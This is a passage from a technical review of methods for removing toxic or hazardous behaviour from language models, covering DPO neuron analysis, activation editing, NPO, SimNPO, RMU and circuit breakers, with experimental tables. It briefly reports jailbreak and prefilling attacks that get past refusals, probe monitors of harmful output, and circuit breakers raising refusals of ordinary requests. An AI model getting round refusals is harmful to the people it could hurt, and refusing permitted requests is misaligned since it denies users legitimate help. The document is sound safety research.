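| Anti-toxic | Negative | Toxicity | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The neurons in the last row have value vectors that point away from toxicity, but their negative activations reverse those vectors, so each neuron adds a little toxicity. The most anti-toxic value vectors, for example, promote swear words and insults when their sign is reversed. Raising the activations towards zero removes some of the added toxicity. This group is the largest in GPT-2 medium because 87% of that model's neurons have negative average activations, compared with about 50% in the other three models.

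The toxic neurons in the bypass account all belong to the first row. Patching every neuron in that row lowered GPT-2's score from 0.545 to 0.407, but Llama's only from 0.496 to 0.488. Patching all four groups had a much larger effect:

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
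| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups together reduces toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieves 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. Yang and colleagues think the patch can outperform DPO because it leaves out the neurons that moved in the wrong direction. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in every model, to 0.853 in GPT-2.

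It is unsurprising that copying these changes reduced toxicity, since the four groups contain more than half of all MLP neurons and include only neurons that had moved away from toxicity. The experiment still shows that the helpful changes are spread widely and that the direction W is a reasonable guide to which changes matter.

Each group's contribution is harder to determine. When the researchers added the groups one at a time, Llama's toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.488, 0.465, 0.391 and finally 0.278. Each group lowered the score more than the one before, although the four contribute about equally when measured along W. The score probably doesn't respond linearly to the shift, in which case adding the groups in a different order would have given them different shares of the reduction.

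The four groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2 medium (roughly swearing, mild insults and sexual terms), about 75% of value vectors were toxic-aligned on at least one direction and anti-toxic on another. The groups are therefore better seen as a way of accounting for DPO's effect than as natural kinds of neuron.

### Imitating DPO without training

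If DPO works through many small changes in predictable directions, it should be possible to make those changes directly. Yang and colleagues do this with *activation editing*, which needs a toxicity direction but no preference pairs, DPO model or weight updates.

They sort the original model's neurons by alignment with W and by the sign of the activation, then select a fraction β of each group. They change each selected activation by a small proportion α, lowering it for toxic-aligned neurons and raising it for anti-toxic ones. As a result, a neuron's contribution shrinks by α if it points towards toxicity and grows by α if it points away. With α = 0.01, each selected activation changes by only 1%, but all the changes are in the same direction, away from toxicity.

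Yang and colleagues report that this outperforms DPO. The comparison below uses α = 0.01 and β = 0.55, the setting they consider the best compromise.

| Model | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, editing | Log perplexity, original | Log perplexity, DPO | Log perplexity, editing | F1, DPO | F1, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 3.08 | 3.15 | 3.08 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
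| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 1.94 | 2.69 | 1.96 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 4.61 | 5.15 | 4.56 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 2.01 | 1.77 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

Editing reduces toxicity clearly more than DPO on Mistral, more by a smaller margin on Gemma, and about as much on GPT-2 and Llama. It has lower perplexity and lower F1 than DPO on all four models. On Llama, DPO reduced F1 by 0.004 from the original 0.225, while editing reduced it by 0.029. I would not say editing outperforms DPO overall, at least on Llama, where the two are about level on toxicity, editing has better perplexity, and DPO has better F1.

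Editing's perplexity advantage is also partly due to a weak DPO baseline. DPO raised Llama's perplexity from about 7.0 to 14.7 in this experiment (converted from log values), but by only 8% in the earlier experiment on Llama 2, so a gentler DPO run might have closed much of the gap. The results for editing are slightly optimistic because the researchers compared settings of α and β on the test prompts.

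Larger values of β reduce toxicity further but also lower F1. With β = 0.8, Llama's toxicity score falls to 0.045 and its F1 to 0.186.

A version without the probe computes the toxicity direction by subtracting the average embedding of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks", from the average embedding of five swear words. At β = 0.55, this version left toxicity higher than DPO did on all four models. At β = 0.8, it left toxicity lower than DPO did on all four, but Llama's log perplexity rose to 5.82 (a perplexity of over 300), so the labelled comments used to train the probe are worth having.

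Editing reached a lower toxicity score on all four models than steering, the most similar method, which subtracts W at the last layer. On Llama, editing also had better perplexity and F1. Spreading the same change over many layers seems to do less damage than applying it all at the last layer. The edit could also be made permanent, because multiplying a neuron's value vector by 0.99 has the same effect as multiplying its activation by 0.99.

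### Many neurons, few directions

A change that involves most of a model's neurons can still be simple if the neurons all push the residual stream in a similar direction. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) found this in a 7B Llama-family model that they trained with DPO on general preference data. They measured how DPO had shifted the final activation for each held-out prompt, and most of these shifts had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to their average. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model's activations brought its behaviour close to that of the original model.

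*Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports a similar result from patching a preference-tuned model's activations into its base model. Four components of the activations at one layer, which accounted for about 15% of the variance, reproduced nearly all of the tuning's effect. Neither study is about toxicity specifically, but both fit the consistent offset in GPT-2.

Other evidence helps explain why toxic neurons looked so important at first. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that DPO made small changes to GPT-2's activations across many tokens and layers, but that the neurons most aligned with the toxicity direction, or most opposed to it, changed the most. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's alignment with W and its change in activation. These results are compatible because the first concerns only the size of the change, while the second also takes its sign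 into account. Individual toxic neurons change more than other neurons do, but there are too few of them to produce most of the effect.

It is uncertain how far these findings generalise. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference methods to three model families and found that the same method could have different internal effects in different families. For example, DPO made preferred and rejected answers harder for a linear probe to separate in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, but they do not report this effect for SmolLM3. They trained only the attention weights, so the study does not directly test the MLP accounts, but the differences between families are a reason for caution about applying a mechanism found in GPT-2 to other models.

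In both accounts of toxicity, DPO suppresses toxic behaviour rather than removing it, leaving the value vectors in place and with them the ability to write toxic text. The accounts differ on where the suppression happens, which matters for making it more durable. Lee and colleagues suggest eliminating the toxic regions instead of bypassing them, or training only the weights responsible. The patching results make that look less promising for larger models. Quieting Llama's 256 most toxic neurons lowered its score by just 0.008, and other vectors can rebuild a toxic one, so an edit that targets individual neurons would probably miss most of the problem.

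## NPO: training on toxic examples alone

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model to make toxic text less probable, using only examples of that text. DPO also needs a non-toxic continuation for each toxic one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) adapted NPO from DPO in *Negative Preference Optimization* to fix problems with gradient ascent, an older and cruder method.

### Gradient ascent on harmful answers

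A language model normally learns by gradient descent on −log π(y | x), which raises the probability of the training text. Gradient ascent takes the same steps in the opposite direction on text the model should forget. This amounts to minimising

L = log π(y⁻ | x)

averaged over the forget set.

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) used it to stop three open models from giving harmful answers. Its forget set came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of questions with harmful answers. The paper argued that bad answers are cheap to collect, because users report them and testers can find more automatically, whereas good answers usually require paid writers.

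On harmful questions outside the forget set, the share of harmful answers fell from 53% to 3% for OPT-1.3B, the smallest model, and from 51.5% to 1% for Llama 2 7B. But the answers were mostly whitespace or nonsense. In OPT-1.3B, the share of distinct tokens in an answer fell from 80% to 10%. Yao and colleagues accepted this, arguing that nonsense is the best result to expect from a model trained only on bad examples.

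Those runs included a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on ordinary questions close to the original model's. Without the penalty, about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent made the model answer even ordinary questions with nonsense. Stopping after about 200 batches didn't solve the problem, because the model still gave other harmful answers to the same questions, even though its loss on the recorded ones was already above 60.

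Yao and colleagues also tried training each model to reply to harmful questions with random, unrelated answers from the ordinary dataset. This helped one of the three models, OPT-1.3B, which then wrote varied text and gave harmful answers 7% of the time. The two larger models mostly repeated a single character.

### Why gradient ascent does not stop

The gradient-ascent loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. The problem gets worse during training because the steps grow. The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Gradient ascent lowers p towards 0, so the gradient grows, for example from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.999 at p = 0.001. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as p rises towards 1.

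Gradient ascent therefore makes its largest updates on text the model no longer generates. These updates change weights the model also uses for all its other text, so its general ability soon suffers. Zhang and colleagues call this *catastrophic collapse*.

### From the DPO loss to the NPO loss

Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the ratios of the new probability to the reference model's probability for the preferred and dispreferred continuations. The DPO loss for one pair is then

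−log σ(β log r⁺ − β log r⁻)

Zhang and colleagues drop the preferred term and multiply the rest by 2/β. Writing r for r⁻ (earlier, r stood for a reward), the loss for one toxic continuation is

L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Dropping the term has the same effect as setting r⁺ to 1, as if each toxic continuation were compared with an imaginary one whose probability never changes. No recorded preference supports this comparison, so NPO's loss has the form of DPO's but not its full justification. The important benefit is that the loss can't fall below zero.

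The gradient is

∇L = w ∇log π(y⁻ | x), where w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Gradient ascent has the same gradient with w = 1, so NPO is gradient ascent with an adjustable weight on each example. The factor 2/β in the loss makes the weight start at 1.

With β = 0.1, r = 1 before training and the weight is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If the log probability of a toxic continuation then falls by 20, r = e⁻²⁰, so r^β = e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and the weight is 0.271/1.135, or about 0.24. The model is now nearly 500 million times less likely to write that continuation, and training pushes against it about a quarter as hard as it did at the start.

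| Fall in log probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 | below 0.001 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

As β approaches 0, r^β approaches 1 for any fixed r, so the weight also approaches 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent. With a large β, training nearly stops after a modest fall in r.

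NPO still has no finite stopping point, because the loss reaches zero only when r does, but it drifts much more slowly than gradient ascent. For a simple logistic classifier with nearly unrelated training examples, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. With β = 0.1, each further fall of 23 in an example's raw score eventually takes about ten times as many steps as the one before. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, so the proof gives a reason to expect NPO to be more stable but doesn't guarantee it.

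### The retain term and the first experiments

In practice, researchers usually add a second term for text that the model should still handle well:

L_total = L_NPO + λ × (average of −log π(y | x) over the retain set)

The constant λ sets how much the retain set counts. Some versions replace the second term with a KL penalty towards the reference model.

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 fictitious authors. These results therefore concern factual knowledge, not toxicity. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

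The benchmark compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models, based on the relative probability each assigns to correct and incorrect answers. Zhang and colleagues counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

When forgetting 5% of the authors, only the NPO variants passed this threshold. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. When forgetting two authors, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then collapsed. NPO could forget half of the authors with λ raised to 5, and 90% with λ = 12.

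The retain term also improved forgetting, up to a weight of about 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The model would then give a fluent but wrong answer, much like a model that had never been trained on text about the author.

This standard is hard to apply to toxicity. Nobody has a copy of GPT-2 trained on the same data without the abuse, and such a model might still answer an insulting prompt with insults. Detoxification also requires more than unlearning particular sentences, because there are many ways to write an insult.

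### SimNPO: dropping the reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO measures progress against the wrong baseline. The ratio r measures how far a text's probability has fallen since training began, but not how probable the text still is.

For example, suppose the model initially gives the tokens of one 20-token toxic continuation a geometric mean probability of 0.9, and those of another 0.1. If the log probability of each continuation falls by 20, the means fall to 0.33 and 0.04. NPO now gives both continuations a weight of 0.24, although the first is still more probable than the second was at the start.

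Fan and colleagues' alternative, SimNPO, replaces r with this average token probability, p̄ = π(y⁻ | x)^(1/|y⁻|), where |y⁻| is the number of tokens. With its optional margin set to zero, the loss is

L = (2/β) log(1 + p̄^β)

and the weight on ∇log π(y⁻ | x) is

w = (1/|y⁻|) × 2p̄^β / (1 + p̄^β)

With β = 2, the second factor starts at 0.90 for the first continuation and 0.02 for the second. SimNPO therefore gives more weight to toxic text that the model is likely to write. NPO initially gives every example a weight of 1, so it behaves like gradient ascent at first. Fan and colleagues found that models lost more general ability in the early epochs with NPO than with SimNPO.

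The division by length addresses the separate problem that long texts can dominate training. The log probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so longer texts tend to produce larger gradients. On TOFU, NPO had a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

When forgetting 5% of the authors, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99 and general ability from 0.57 to 0.58 (the original model scored 0.62). Forget quality is a p-value, and both methods are far above the 0.05 threshold, so SimNPO's higher score is only weak evidence of a closer match.

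Later comparisons don't show a consistent winner. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting and general ability on TOFU with newer Llama models. When 10% of the authors were removed from Llama 3.1 8B, NPO scored 0.57 for forgetting and 0.70 for ability, while SimNPO scored 0.18 and 0.72. SimNPO had barely changed the model, so its settings may explain more of this gap than its loss does.

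### Tests on harmful and toxic text

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested both methods on a harmful tendency, using answers from the BeaverTails dataset that encourage animal abuse. They stopped each method once its predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.01, so the two methods are compared at roughly equal levels of side effects.

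One test measured the average probability that the model gave to each token of abusive answers when the prompt contained five examples of other abusive answers.

| Model | No unlearning | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.144 | 0.079 | 0.176 |

With examples in the prompt, SimNPO did much better than NPO on Llama. On Qwen, SimNPO did worse than leaving the model unchanged, while NPO nearly halved the probability of abusive answers. The researchers allowed only five tuning trials per method in this test, so some of the difference may be luck. Without examples in the prompt, the best existing method lowered that probability about as much as the researchers' own method did, but further fine-tuning brought the abusive answers back.

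*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports less success with NPO, which it left out of its comparison because the method did not work well on harmful responses, even after much tuning. That version of NPO had no safe responses to train on. There are no published scores for the attempt, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits with Yao and colleagues' difficulty in getting sensible text by training on bad examples alone.

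Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested NPO and DPO on toxicity by training GPT-2 small on the synthetic pairs. On the toxic half of that dataset, NPO reached a toxicity score of 0.139 and DPO 0.151. Leaving out the preferred term therefore did no obvious harm in GPT-2 small, though NPO did poorly on the larger Gemma 2B. They describe NPO as also using the pairs, which suggests that the non-toxic continuations entered through a retain term.

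### What the model writes instead

The NPO loss depends only on the probability of the toxic text. When that probability falls, the probability of other text must rise, and the loss is the same whichever text that is.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when training lowers one token's raw score and leaves the others unchanged. If the unwanted token had probability p, another token's probability rises from q to q/(1 − p) once the unwanted token is gone. Suppose a model gives one insult a probability of 0.6, a second insult 0.3 and a harmless word 0.1. Removing the first insult raises the second to 0.75 and the harmless word to 0.25, so the model still usually writes an insult.

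Real training can be less favourable still, because the squeezing effect described in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* gives the most probable remaining token more than its proportional share. NPO's falling weight should limit this by making updates smaller late in training, when the effect is strongest.

Li and colleagues saw such substitutions on TOFU. When asked what language an author writes in, the original model answered, "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." After NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The average probability of the recorded answers had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, so NPO would have passed a test based on the exact wording. Gradient ascent instead made the model repeat the word "always".

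To check whether this was typical, they sampled alternative answers from the original model and grouped them by probability. The most probable group was also the closest in meaning to the recorded answers. Both gradient ascent and NPO initially made this group more probable. The increase disappeared when gradient ascent wrecked the model, but it persisted under NPO.

Their solution is to sample the model's own most confident answers and lower their probability too. On toxic prompts, a classifier would first have to separate the toxic samples from the harmless ones. After "Holy", for instance, "cow" was already one of GPT-2's most probable continuations, and training against it would remove the word that should replace the obscenity. NPO should work well in cases like this, where the model's second choice is harmless and removing the first is enough.

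The answers that NPO moves a model towards are not random, though. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether another NPO step at earlier checkpoints would make the model's final answers more probable. It would at every checkpoint they tested, which suggests that NPO moves the model steadily towards particular alternatives, determined by which answers the model already gives a high probability.

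They found that in DPO, the preferred term accounted for most of this steering on prompts like those in training. On less familiar prompts, the push away from dispreferred answers became the stronger influence later in training. So even when training uses pairs, a model's answers to unfamiliar prompts may depend partly on which answers were already next most likely.

*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) found that training on negative examples alone could make a model's answers about forgotten facts less coherent, while training on positive examples alone left too much of the knowledge in place. Its method uses both, with plausible alternative answers as the positive examples.

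The quality of those alternatives matters. When Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on TOFU with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, the model began to give that answer to common-knowledge questions as well. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) uses NPO to make harmful responses less likely and teaches refusals separately, through ordinary training. A retain set can serve a similar purpose to this refusal training if it contains harmless replies to the same prompts, as Sondej and colleagues' did.

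For detoxification, cost is a fairly weak reason to use toxic examples alone, because GPT-2 generated the non-toxic halves of the synthetic pairs and no writers had to be paid. NPO makes more sense when someone has a collection of abusive outputs, such as those from user reports, and no reliable way to generate a good reply to each prompt.

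## RMU and circuit breakers: pushing toxic activations elsewhere

DPO and NPO train a model to change how probable a text is, through whatever internal changes achieve this. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and circuit breakers instead use losses that specify what should happen to the activations on unwanted text, which in turn changes the probabilities. Researchers designed RMU to remove hazardous knowledge and circuit breakers to stop chat models from giving harmful answers. On toxic language, both methods have done worse than DPO with unfamiliar prompts, although circuit breakers beat DPO in GPT-2 medium with prompts like those in the training data.

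### RMU: one random target for all unwanted text

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The forget set consisted of biology papers and GitHub passages about hacking, and the retain set was Wikitext.

The method starts by choosing a layer ℓ. Let h(t) be the activation for token t at that layer in the model being trained, and h₀(t) the activation for the same token in the reference model. RMU then draws a random vector u, with every entry between 0 and 1 before scaling to length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout training. The forget loss is

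L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − cu‖²

where the constant c sets the length of the target. The retain loss keeps ordinary text where it was:

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Training minimises L_forget + αL_retain, where α sets how much retention counts.

The gradient of the forget loss with respect to h(t) is proportional to h(t) − cu, so each step pushes the activation straight towards cu, which is the same for every token. If training fully succeeded, the activations for "virus" and "the" in a hazardous passage would be identical at layer ℓ, and a token's own activation would no longer contain information that later layers could use to identify the word.

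Li and colleagues found that updating only the MLPs in three layers, ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ, was enough. This saves memory on large models. The later layers keep their original weights and fail only because their input has changed. The researchers acknowledge that RMU may therefore obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

### Why the target's length matters

RMU grew out of an earlier method, CUT, which pushed activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues varied CUT's components and found that the direction hardly mattered. CUT worked because it increased the norm of the activations, and random vectors with the same norm worked just as well.

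They suggest that later layers have difficulty processing such long activations. The geometry of the residual stream is a plausible explanation. A layer's output of length 3 can turn an activation of length 10 by up to 17 degrees, but it can turn one of length 300 by at most 0.6 degrees, so later layers can barely move the longer activation away from the random direction.

A suitable value of c therefore depends on the usual length of the model's activations. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for two larger models. A target of length 6.5 stretches an activation of length 1 but shrinks one of length 10. Activations tend to grow longer in later layers, so a value that works at one layer may be too small at a later one.

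Adaptive RMU addresses this by setting the length separately for each forget example. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, the coefficient depends on the length of the example's activations in the reference model. With a constant s, the forget loss becomes

L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − s‖h₀(t)‖u‖²

With s = 5, the target is always five times as long as the original activation. The retain loss is the same as in RMU. Adaptive RMU disrupts activations more consistently across models and layers, but its target direction is still random, so it is no more meaningful than RMU's.

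### RMU on hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues tested RMU on 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that they had written for the purpose. Guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Layer ℓ | c | α | Biosecurity accuracy | Cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
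| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. Yao and colleagues' version of gradient ascent lowered Zephyr's biosecurity score only to 59.5%, and it also reduced the MMLU score to 44.7%. After RMU, linear probes trained on the activations did only slightly better than chance on the hazardous questions.

The damage spread to neighbouring subjects. Zephyr's accuracy on the MMLU questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, about the level of guessing, and from 65% to 45% in computer security. College biology lost only about 5 points. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove international and professional law instead, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. RMU seems to train the model to recognise a subject area and perform worse on whatever falls inside it.

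The choice of retain set probably contributed. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better with Wikitext because a retain set close to the forget set tended to reteach the model the unwanted material. With Wikitext, however, the loss contains little information to help the model distinguish virology from bioweapons.

### Circuit breakers: turning activations by 90 degrees

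*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a cleverly worded prompt can get past the refusal and draw out a full answer. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the harmful answer itself, whatever prompt the user wrote.

They considered RMU's random target but found that it needed a lot of tuning, and in their tests a version with a fixed random unit vector failed to converge. Instead, their main method, representation rerouting, pushes each activation away from its own original direction:

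L_reroute = ReLU(cos(h(t), h₀(t)))

The cosine is 1 at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and 0 when the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the loss has no further effect once the activation has turned 90 degrees. DPO and NPO have no such stopping point. The loss also doesn't depend on the activation's length, so there is no c to choose, although Zou and colleagues observed that the activations often became much longer anyway.

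The retain loss is the distance ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖ on ordinary text, much as in RMU but not squared. The balance between the two losses changes during training. At step t of T (t now counts steps, not tokens), the total loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_reroute + α(t/2T) L_retain

| Point in training | Weight on rerouting | Weight on retention |
|---|---|---|
| Start | α | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.75α | 0.25α |
| End | 0.5α | 0.5α |

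The low initial weight on retention does little harm because the model starts as a copy of the original, so there is nothing to restore. As rerouting begins to disturb how the model processes ordinary text, the retention term pulls it back towards the original more strongly.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained small added matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of the full weights. The retain set contained ordinary conversations and examples of refusals. The forget set contained harmful answers, many with the requests removed. A model that refuses well rarely produces the activations of a harmful answer when it sees the request, so training on the answer alone reaches those activations more reliably and leaves the refusal mechanism intact.

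### Circuit breakers on chat models

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, without an attack and with nine kinds of attack. The average share of requests that succeeded fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. When an attacker wrote the opening words of a harmful answer and let Llama-3 continue, the success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Scores on general benchmarks dropped by less than 1%, but Llama-3 refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%.

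They also tried a simpler defence that leaves the model unchanged. A probe monitors the activations as the model generates text, and if it detects a harmful token, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. On Mistral, across five of the test settings, the average attack success rate fell from 80.6% to 19.0% with a linear probe and to 14.3% with a small neural network, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. The attackers in this test did not know about the probe, so the results may overstate its robustness. Still, detection alone achieved most of the benefit, which suggests that circuit breakers act as a detector and a disruption trained into the same weights, and so can only disrupt what they detect.

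Zou and colleagues divided the training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Every model resisted its own category well. Resistance to the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training data, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalised less than training on a broad one such as illegal activities.

### SPUNGE: RMU on hate speech

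*Split, Unlearn, Merge* (Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) applied RMU to toxic language using ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about 13 demographic groups. Most of ToxiGen's toxic statements are implicit, such as stereotypes, and contain no swear words or slurs. The forget set consisted of the more toxic statements about five of the groups: Mexicans, women, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people with physical disabilities.

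SPUNGE builds on an existing unlearning method. It splits the forget set by demographic group, applies the method to each part in a separate copy of the model, and then merges the copies. The merge keeps the largest weight changes from each copy. Where the copies' changes to a weight have opposite signs, it averages only those with the prevailing sign.

For comparison, they also tested *task vector negation*, which fine-tunes the model on toxic text and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. The new weights are θ₀ − (θ_tox − θ₀), where θ₀ is the original weights and θ_tox is the fine-tuned weights.

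| Zephyr-7B | Toxic completions | Perplexity of completions | Average accuracy on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20.48% | 7.62 | 65.72% |
| RMU | 14.61% | 8.05 | 65.92% |
| RMU with SPUNGE | 9.89% | 8.03 | 65.97% |
| Task vector negation | 5.65% | 8.36 | 65.67% |
| Negation with SPUNGE | 3.88% | 8.66 | 65.53% |

A classifier trained on ToxiGen judged the completions, and a larger model, Llama 2 13B, measured their perplexity. RMU alone removed 29% of the toxic completions, whereas negation removed 72%. Even with SPUNGE, RMU did worse than negation alone.

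The ranking was reversed for hazardous knowledge. In preliminary tests, Kadhe and colleagues could not use negation to remove that knowledge without harming general performance, while RMU roughly halved the biosecurity score. Because both rankings came from the same model, this is some of the best evidence that toxicity needs a different method than hazardous knowledge does.

This isn't conclusive, though, because RMU used the values of c, α and ℓ that Li and colleagues had chosen for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and a search on toxic text might have found better ones. Kadhe and colleagues did not get satisfactory results from RMU on Llama 2 7B because they found its settings difficult to tune. Negation also worked on that model, cutting toxic completions from 15.95% to 4.26%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 15.0% to 8.1%. That drop is hidden in the average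 over ten benchmarks.

The gain from splitting by group is also hard to interpret. The separate forget sets were small, so the copies trained for two epochs and stopped early if their activations had moved far enough from the originals. This training schedule could explain some of the improvement from 14.61% to 9.89%. If the splitting itself helped, a likely reason is that statements about one group have more in common than toxic statements in general, which makes them easier for RMU to recognise.

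### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 medium and Gemma 2B as baselines for REPO. They trained the models on the synthetic pairs, then measured toxicity on prompts like those in the pairs and on the challenge prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model and method | Prompts like the training data | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, unmodified | 0.281 | 0.513 |
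| GPT-2 medium, RMU | 0.215 (−23%) | 0.363 (−29%) |
| GPT-2 medium, circuit breakers | 0.120 (−57%) | 0.332 (−35%) |
| GPT-2 medium, DPO | 0.144 (−49%) | 0.224 (−56%) |
| Gemma 2B, unmodified | 0.208 | 0.486 |
| Gemma 2B, RMU | 0.206 (−1%) | 0.356 (−27%) |
| Gemma 2B, circuit breakers | 0.160 (−23%) | 0.412 (−15%) |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.146 (−30%) | 0.244 (−50%) |

In GPT-2 medium, circuit breakers reduced toxicity more than DPO did on familiar prompts, but much less on RealToxicityPrompts. A test on held-out synthetic pairs alone would have wrongly ranked circuit breakers above DPO.

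RMU reduced toxicity slightly more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones in GPT-2 medium, and much more in Gemma. However, its effect was weak on both sets in GPT-2 medium, and it had almost no effect on the familiar prompts in Gemma. Its output on toxic prompts was also largely unintelligible, so even its modest reductions overstate its usefulness.

The settings may explain part of these results. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used c = 500 for RMU on all the models they tested, although the right value depends on the model. For circuit breakers on GPT-2 medium, they used a learning rate 50 times as high as for DPO, which may have made the model overfit the synthetic pairs. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, since it was the same for both methods on Gemma and circuit breakers still did less well on RealToxicityPrompts.

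### Why the methods transfer poorly

DPO generalised better from the same synthetic pairs, so the narrow training data cannot be the only cause of the circuit breaker's weaker generalisation. One possible reason is that DPO shifts the residual stream consistently, which lowers the scores of toxic words generally. The circuit-breaker loss only requires each activation to leave its own original direction, without requiring them to move in a common one. The model can therefore learn a separate response to each familiar pattern without learning one that works on unfamiliar patterns.

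RMU's single layer is another possible weakness, though the problem is probably not that a change at one layer is too small. Everything after layer ℓ receives the altered activation, and on hazardous knowledge this was enough. But the layers up to ℓ must be able to tell the unwanted text apart from ordinary text. If they cannot, the same activation z has to serve both losses, and the best compromise is

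z = (cu + αh₀) / (1 + α)

With α = 1,200, the value Kadhe and colleagues used, z moves less than a thousandth of the way from h₀ to the random target. This is an extreme case, since the layers can usually separate the two kinds of text to some extent. Such a small shift would fit the results on Zephyr, where the completions stayed fluent and most of the toxic ones remained.

Technical vocabulary should be easy to recognise by layer 7, but an insult or a stereotype may depend on how ordinary words combine. Atil and colleagues found signs that early layers separate toxic text less well, and an RMU-style loss reduced toxicity by only 2–3% in their tests on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Using a later or additional layer might therefore help, but the original circuit breakers already used two layers, so adding one is unlikely to be enough. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues do not list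 the layers they chose in their settings, so this explanation is hard to check for GPT-2.

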